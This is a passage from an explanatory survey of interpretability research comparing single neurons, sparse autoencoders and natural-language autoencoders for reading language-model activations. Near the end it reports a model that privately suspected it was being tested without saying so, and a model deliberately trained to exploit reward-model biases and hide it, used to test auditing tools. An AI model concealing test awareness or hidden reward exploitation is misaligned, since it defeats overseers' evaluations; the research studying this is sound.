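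Some Claude 3 Sonnet features are also hard to explain this way. The Golden Gate Bridge's Chinese name shares no tokens with its Greek name or with a photograph of the bridge, so we wouldn't expect random weights to connect them. The code-error feature fired on "rihgt" in a program but not in an English sentence, so it can't simply be a feature for that string of letters.

The circles are an intermediate case. In an untrained model the twelve months start out as unrelated random vectors, so there should be no clear circle. But averaging over earlier tokens could produce a faint one, because seasonal words such as "ski" appear more often near some months than others. An untrained copy of GPT-2 would be a useful control for the shape, but not for the calendar questions, where the evidence comes from changing a trained model's answers.

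### The argument that neurons were readable all along

SAEs became popular because single neurons seemed hopeless to interpret. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) argues that this view was largely a mistake, and that the field misread its main evidence for superposition. Cammarata, who works at Goodfire, helped produce some of that evidence while at OpenAI. If the paper is right, there may be no need to train a second network to explain the first.

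One neuron in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, Cammarata now thinks it was detecting a V shape common to both. In another well-known example from the same network, a car detector seemed to spread its output over a set of dog neurons. Cammarata and Chris Olah, who found this circuit in 2019, had thought the network was storing the car there for later layers to retrieve. But no later neuron reads that combination, and Cammarata knows of no second published circuit with the right structure.

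InceptionV1's last layer had seemed the least interpretable, with almost no neurons that anyone could understand. Cammarata blames an architecture that overloaded the later layers, and weak tools for studying them. In a network of the same size, trained on the same data but with more modern architectural choices, Cammarata judged 99 to 100% of the last layer's neurons easy to interpret. Networks across a 300-fold range of sizes were also interpretable. Neurons in the smaller networks covered broader categories rather than combining unrelated things. For example, a smaller network had one neuron for many kinds of car where a larger network had several.

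The toy networks that demonstrated superposition don't contradict this. Their invented features had nothing in common, so there was no broader category for a neuron to cover. How closely real concepts resemble those features is still an open question. The retraining experiment shows that a network of that size can do without confusing neurons, but not why the original network had them. To investigate that, Cammarata also retrained the original architecture and followed the neurons that were hardest to interpret as they developed. They seemed to start responding to related concepts rather than unrelated ones.

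Other studies of vision networks favoured learned directions over single neurons. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied SAEs to the network's early layers and found curve detectors for orientations that no single neuron seemed to detect. The SAEs also split some polysemantic neurons into more coherent parts. Cammarata's explanation concerns overloaded late layers, so it doesn't obviously cover these early-layer results. In AlexNet, an early image network, *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that explanations based on principal components were more complete and easier to understand than those based on neurons.

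### Ninety per cent with one main job

Cammarata makes a similar claim about language models. In preliminary audits of the open model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of neuron poles (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) had one main function. About 7% had two related functions, and 2 to 4% remained unexplained. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata started found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

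On this account, many neurons that seem to do several things are examples of *recursive generalization*, in which a neuron's function extends to related patterns as it learns. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

Whether a neuron seems to respond to one thing again depends on how loosely the reader defines relatedness. Someone who saw only the finished neuron might call "iy" and "do it yourself" unrelated, while someone with a looser standard could connect almost any two things. Watching the neuron develop helps because it shows the intermediate stage. Cammarata acknowledges that the percentages depend on what counts as one thing and how many weak activations are included, and treats them as a rough guide rather than a score.

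Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) reported more formal tests a few weeks later in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, using the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Its MLP neurons are divided into many small blocks called experts. A router sends each token to a few experts, and a shared expert processes every token.

In their first test, the researchers switched off the weakest 92.2% of activations in the chosen experts, which raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. A person trying to explain a prediction could therefore ignore most of the neurons. The researchers also found that most neurons had either one kind of function or one that mattered far more than the rest, though they concede that some neurons are polysemantic.

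They then had AI agents write a description of each neuron and tested it in three ways:

1. A judge model used the description to tell passages that activate the neuron from random text, and was right 95% of the time.
2. A model simulated the neuron's strong activations from the description. Substituting these for the real ones repaired 73% of the damage from removing the neuron, measured against the most that could be repaired.
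3. A model used the description to write text that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a sample of 10 billion tokens.

The first test is fairly easy because it uses random text, most of which even a description as vague as "sports" would rule out. Text that nearly fits the description would make it harder. The simulation is more impressive because it has to predict when the neuron fires and how strongly, and the model's own performance measures whether the prediction is good enough, but it covers only strong activations. The third test shows that the description identifies something that activates the neuron, but other things might activate it too.

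Both Goodfire pieces come from a company that sells interpretability products. According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*, OpenAI has held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, and OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. These commercial interests are a reason to look for results from people outside the company.

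### Replies and outside tests

Several researchers thought the essay claimed too much. *Media Monitor* relays three reactions from the MIT Technology Review article. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how a leading model works, and thought the essay would mislead the public about the state of the field. Neel Nanda found the essay interesting but not a significant update to the big picture. Cammarata agreed that some readers had taken the claims too far, and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

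The most detailed reply concerns the 92.2% figure. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each token if their loss is to rise by no more than 2.9%. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number of them:

| Model family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
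| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, still well above the 7.8% that Tigges and colleagues kept. Part of the difference is that they left the shared expert untouched and didn't count it. With it included, their model keeps about 18% of its active neurons. Ranking all the neurons together lowers the requirement to 12%.

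inneratom-ai also suspect that the router makes neurons look tidier than they are. An expert that receives only certain kinds of token has little opportunity to respond to anything else. In two other mixture-of-experts models, neurons looked nearly as selective when k-means sorted the tokens and the router played no part. They haven't yet run this check on the model Goodfire used, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token. Nor have they tested the claim that 90% of neuron poles have one main job, though they plan to.

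These counts affect how much work a full explanation would take, but each neuron can still be readable on its own even when there are many. inneratom-ai themselves credit researchers at Transluce with showing in 2025 that circuits made of neurons can be sparse and faithful to the model.

Further support came from *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), work from Anthropic's fellowship programme that examined both what makes neurons fire and what they contribute to the output. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds the token "John" both when it fires for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and when it fires for the Gospel of John. Judged only by the inputs that activate it, the neuron looks polysemantic, and its automated label doesn't mention John. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about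 1% or fewer of sampled cases. Facts were spread over many neurons, but those neurons generally represented related concepts.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tested neurons on practical tasks and found that they steered models about as well as trained methods did. Neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search but usually less well than a classifier trained on labelled examples. Doing worse than such classifiers is also the main weakness of SAEs. All this work used open models, and testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, points out that nobody outside the big laboratories knows whether the results hold for their private architectures.

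### What readable neurons would leave for SAEs

Even if every MLP neuron had one clear function, superposition could still be common elsewhere. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like it in the residual stream but not in the neurons, because the residual stream needs more compression and superposition everywhere would create too much interference.

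*Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* explains that a neuron can respond to several things without superposition. For instance, a layer might represent no more concepts than it has dimensions, along directions that are at right angles to each other but don't line up with its neurons. Neurons that respond to several things therefore don't prove superposition. Even if the neurons in one part of a network each respond to a single thing, there may be superposition in another part.

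Most of the SAEs in the earlier cases take the residual stream as input, and its individual coordinates have no privileged meaning. Finding out what the stream holds at a given token therefore still requires directions, whether from an SAE, a probe or the neurons that write to it. The circles in GPT-2 and the features in Claude 3 Sonnet could hold up even if Cammarata's argument is correct, although an account based on neurons might be simpler.

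Analysis of neurons has explained calendar sums in more detail than the circle did. Shone and Dunlap also compared neurons before and after fine-tuning in models with emergent misalignment, to find the ones responsible for the new behaviour. OpenAI had used an SAE for the same purpose. In the base64 case, however, no single neuron closely matched the letter feature.

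## How training frequency and labelling favour familiar concepts

In nearly every case so far, the concept already had a name, and researchers were surprised by its shape or what it did. This may be because models mostly represent things that people talk about. But SAEs might turn up familiar concepts even in a model full of unfamiliar ones, because their training favours patterns that are common in text, labelling favours features that fit a short English phrase, and researchers tend to ignore whatever the dictionary leaves out.

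### Which concepts get a feature

An SAE's loss is an average over tokens, so how much a feature lowers the loss depends partly on how often it helps. A feature that reduces the error by 1 on one token in a thousand lowers the average by 0.001, while a feature that reduces the error by 10 on one token in a million lowers the average by only 0.00001. Similarly, the recovery principle of Peng and colleagues guarantees recovery only for the most common atomic features.

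To measure the effect in Claude 3 Sonnet, Templeton and colleagues gave the model a phrase such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", took the five features most active on the last token, and had Claude label them. A person then judged whether any label singled out the concept. A label about mid-century physicists "such as" Feynman failed, but one about mid-century physicists, "especially" Feynman, just passed.

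Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough and name many streets in a lot of them, but the researchers found features in their widest dictionary for only about 60% of the boroughs. They also checked 100 to 200 names in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. In each dictionary, a concept had a 50% chance of having its own feature when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live features. This frequency was roughly once per million tokens for the narrowest dictionary and once per 12 million for the widest. By the same rule, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion live features to have that chance.

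A concept without its own feature can still be present in the reconstruction. Templeton and colleagues point out that a feature for large cities that aren't capitals and another for New York state would together identify New York City. But someone reading the features one at a time would not find the concept of New York City.

The missing boroughs all have names, so frequency favours common concepts over rare ones, whether or not they are named. This would leave most unnamed concepts without features only if most of them were rare. We can't tell from the study whether they are, because it measured frequency by searching text for single words. An unnamed pattern that is common enough should get a feature, as the hundred kinds of "the" did in the one-layer model.

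### How a language model labels a feature

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, describe a typical procedure:

1. Run 10 million tokens of text through the model and the SAE, and record where each feature fires.
2. For each feature, pick 40 passages of 32 tokens in which it fires.
3. Show the passages to a language model, with the active tokens marked and their strengths listed, and ask for a short description.
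4. Give the description to a scoring model and test how well it predicts what the feature does.

There are several ways to do the last step.

| Score | Task for the scoring model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Predict the feature's strength on each token | Correlation with the real strengths |
| Detection | Decide which passages activate the feature | How well it separates them from other passages |
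| Fuzzing | Decide whether the marked tokens are the ones that activate the feature | How well it separates correct from incorrect markings |
| Intervention | Read text that the model wrote while the feature was turned up | How much more likely the description becomes |

The intervention score is the average of

log p(description | steered text) − log p(description | ordinary text)

where p is the probability that the scoring model gives to the description. The other three scores test only when the feature fires.

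Many procedures label a feature using the passages on which it activates most strongly. Paulo and colleagues found that this produces short, specific labels that are less accurate for weaker activations. Scoring the labels on the strongest passages too will miss this inaccuracy. Suppose a feature activates on 1,000 tokens, and its label fits all of the strongest 100 but only half of the rest. The label would score 100% on the strongest 100 tokens, though it fits only 55% of all 1,000. Sampling passages across all activation strengths reduces this problem, but the labels can then become too broad to be informative.

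Templeton and colleagues are less worried about weak activations because the strongest ones affect the model's behaviour most. That is a reasonable argument for using a label to summarise what a feature mainly does. It is less helpful when looking for an unfamiliar concept, because the cases that don't fit the label may be the only sign of one.

### Features without a good label

Some features have a clear effect but no clear trigger. Paulo and colleagues found one in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model write words related to reputation, although no simple description covers the texts that activate it. Its detection score was only 0.6, against 0.5 for guessing. Features with low fuzzing scores tended to have slightly higher intervention scores, so judging features only by their inputs will wrongly dismiss some as meaningless.

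Other features fire too rarely to be labelled. In a dictionary of 131,000 features for the same model, an average of 30% per layer fired no more than 200 times in the 10 million tokens, and 15% never fired. Much of this was due to the choice of text. With a sample closer to the SAE's training data, only 1% never fired.

In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) sampled 10,000 features from a Gemma 2 2B dictionary with a million entries. They kept only features that fired in at least 15 passages out of 2 million tokens and still fired when those passages were cut to about 20 tokens. Only 2,061 features passed, and 1,347 of them (13% of the original sample) had a label score of at least 0.9. The researchers acknowledge that this filter may favour simple features. They never tested most of the other 87%, so those features may also have good labels. But a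 claim that "most features are interpretable" often applies only to features that passed this kind of filter.

The scores themselves are also unreliable. Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, scored the same features repeatedly while changing one part of the procedure at a time. They measured reliability as

variance between features / (variance between features + variance within a feature)

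which is near 1 if each feature keeps its own score and near 0 if the differences between features are noise. When they changed only the random sample of passages, the estimate for simulation was about zero in both of their models, and for detection it was 0.18 and 0.07. The ten best features on one sample had almost no more overlap with the ten best on another than chance would give. Average scores barely moved, so a paper that reports only averages would not reveal the problem.

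Selecting features by their scores removes some that have no familiar description, but it also removes familiar ones more or less at random. Labelling still favours familiar concepts, because a language model asked to describe a feature will give a description even when the feature comes from a partly random dictionary. Bhalla and colleagues warn that labelling the pieces of a curved shape separately can also produce a false meaning.

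### The part of the activations that SAEs miss

The SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet left up to 35% of the variance in its activation vectors unexplained, and this unexplained part has no features to label. Wider dictionaries leave less unexplained, but Gao and colleagues had found that the error seemed to be levelling off above zero. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) studied the remaining error in two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B.

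They split the reconstruction error into two parts:

x − x̂ = Bx + r

B is the matrix that best predicts the error from the original activation vector x, and r is the part of the error that no such matrix can predict. Bx accounted for between 15% and 72% of the error's variance, depending on the SAE, although one might expect the error to be close to random. This suggests the SAEs were largely failing to learn whole regions of activation space.

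With the number of active features held fixed, Bx shrank as the dictionaries widened, presumably because wider SAEs learned features that narrower ones lacked. In the middle layers, r stayed roughly constant. Wider SAEs also tended to fail on the same tokens as narrower ones. When the researchers trained new SAEs on Bx and r separately, the one for r reconstructed its data less well, and its features scored about five percentage points lower on interpretability.

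The remainder, r, also affects what the model writes, since adding it back to the reconstruction repaired the model's predictions about as much as its size would suggest. The researchers think r may contain nonlinear combinations of features, which no SAE could learn, however wide. Such combinations would be an unfamiliar kind of structure, but they would not be evidence of unfamiliar concepts. The size of the remainder limits how well a list of features can show either the presence or the absence of such concepts.

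### Features that are active much of the time

Other features are easy to overlook because they fire too often. A feature that is active on a third of all tokens has no obvious theme, and some researchers had treated such features as faults and added penalties to remove them. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, examined features that fire on more than 10% of tokens, mainly in Gemma 2 2B.

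Researchers tested whether SAE training creates these dense features by removing the directions the features cover from the activation vectors and training a new SAE. The new SAE learned almost no dense features. When they instead removed the directions of an equal number of ordinary features, the new SAE still learned dense ones. The dense features therefore reflect something in the activations. Many come in pairs that point in opposite directions, so each pair covers both ends of a line.

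Several groups turned out to have a recognisable role:

- Some track how far a token is from the start of the text, paragraph or sentence. The paragraph features ignored line breaks that the researchers had added only for formatting.
- One pair follows the entropy of the model's output, meaning how widely it spreads its probability over possible next tokens. Removing the pair lowered the entropy.
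- In the last layer, some features raise or lower the probability of all tokens that begin with a particular letter.

The meaning of the strangest group of features seems to depend on the text. One pair distinguished casino facts from the search for a buyer in one passage, and healthcare from a press conference in another. When the researchers steered with pairs like this, a language model judged which side the result resembled. For the most successful pairs, the judge was undecided in 2 to 5% of cases when the examples of each side came from the same text, and in 53 to 80% when they came from other texts. If these features temporarily mark whatever is under discussion, no fixed label could be right. Sun and colleagues can't rule out that they instead represent some general property that is hard to describe.

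These results support the sceptic by showing that an ordinary search for neatly labelled features misses working parts of the model. They also weaken the claim that SAEs find only familiar things, because the SAE had learned these features and people set them aside. More than half of the dense features remain unexplained, and some may be noisy mixtures of ordinary ones.

### Familiar labels on unfamiliar boundaries

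Even a good label does not specify exactly which passages activate a feature. To test this, Tian and colleagues had a language model write ten new passages resembling those that activate a feature, without showing it a label, and counted how many activated the feature. Of the 1,347 well-labelled features, 82 activated on half or fewer of the new passages, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. The passages seem to have been suitable, since people judged 79% of those that failed to activate a feature "indistinguishable" from its real examples, compared with 83% of further real examples.

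About 6% of the well-labelled features miss at least half of the texts they seem to be about. Some may mark a distinction that nobody has noticed, as the base64 feature did before Chen decoded its examples. Others probably have gaps caused by absorption, which would fit the finding that sensitivity falls as dictionaries widen. The test doesn't distinguish between the two, so somebody has to study the misses one feature at a time.

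A feature can also cover more than its label does. Templeton and colleagues describe a "transit infrastructure" feature that fires strongly on trains, ferries, tunnels and bridges, but also on wormholes. It fires weakly on text such as instructions about which holes to put mechanical parts through. The feature may represent something like a way through or across, for which English has no everyday word. This is speculation from a few examples, but it shows how a familiar label could discourage people from looking further.

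The most surprising findings did not depend on a new label, which is the best reply to the sceptic. With the weekdays, the surprise was their order, and with the toxic persona, it was the role of a familiar type of character in spreading bad behaviour. Labelling single features can't reveal either kind of fact, but it doesn't stop researchers from finding them by grouping the features or intervening on them.

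### Describing activations in English

In May 2026, Anthropic published a method that drops the dictionary altogether. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of a language model. The first, the verbalizer, receives an activation vector in place of one token in its prompt and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The second, the reconstructor, reads only those paragraphs and tries to produce the original vector. Training minimises the average of

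‖x − R(V(x))‖²

where V is the verbalizer and R is the reconstructor. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, because its output is text: it writes several descriptions of each vector, and those that lead to a smaller error earn a higher reward.

This objective doesn't require readable English, and in early experiments some verbalizers drifted into garbled text while the reconstructions improved. The researchers therefore first train both models on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, which they asked to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each text. A penalty then keeps the verbalizer from moving too far from that starting point. The finished systems explain 60 to 80% of the variance.

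One early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. Descriptions of its activations repeatedly included the idea that the user's first language was "really" Russian, well before the model wrote any Russian. This led the researchers to faulty training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but not the answer. The method also found signs that Opus 4.6 thought it was being tested. These appeared in more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never mentioned that it suspected a test.

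A direct comparison between an SAE and a verbalizer used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained on documents about an invented Oxford study of biases in reward models. They had then trained it to exploit those biases and hide that it was doing so. AI agents investigated the model with different tools, whose own training data did not include the documents. The SAE had features for individual biases, such as putting chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connected them. The verbalizer's descriptions referred to known reward-model biases and sometimes named the Oxford study. The verbalizer had an advantage because it began as a copy of the altered model and so already contained what that model had learned. A verbalizer trained on a later layer mentioned particular biases but not the connecting idea.

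### Whether English loosens or tightens the filter

Natural language autoencoders, which describe activations in sentences, are less biased towards frequent concepts than SAEs, because a sentence can combine common words into an idea too rare to have its own dictionary entry, such as a user who writes in English but is secretly a Russian speaker. These descriptions can also reveal things the model doesn't report when asked. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) asked Qwen3-8B to guess a blogger's age group, the period of a book, and an essay writer's native language. The model usually guessed better from descriptions of its own activations than from the text itself. However, these are familiar attributes that the researchers had chosen in advance.

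The bias towards concepts with names is probably stronger in verbalizers than in SAEs. An SAE can learn a direction before anyone has a name for it, and researchers can steer with it or study the texts that activate it. A verbalizer has to express the same information in English or leave it out. It could in principle invent a private code, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign of one. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French barely affected the reconstructions. This is reassuring for anyone who wants to read the descriptions, but it also means they mostly convey what ordinary language can already express.

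A description can also help the reconstructor without being true. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that good reconstruction shows only that a text contains enough to identify the activation, as a postcode can identify a street without describing it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that descriptions made many false claims about the input, though general themes were more reliable than details. The rate of false claims in their systems stayed roughly flat during training. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that the rate grew in several open models. They slowed this growth by training the verbalizer to narrow down a range of possible activations instead of matching a single one.

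More training doesn't necessarily bring out more of what a model represents. Bazzani and Mossing found that descriptions became less useful for identifying a book's period and for revealing the method behind a mathematical answer, even as reconstruction kept improving. They suggest details that help reconstruction may displace those that help an investigator. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that a model may be unable to put some information into words, and that their method can't show the geometry of representations. For example, a verbalizer could describe an activation as being about Tuesday, but this would not reveal that the representation of Tuesday lies on a circle.
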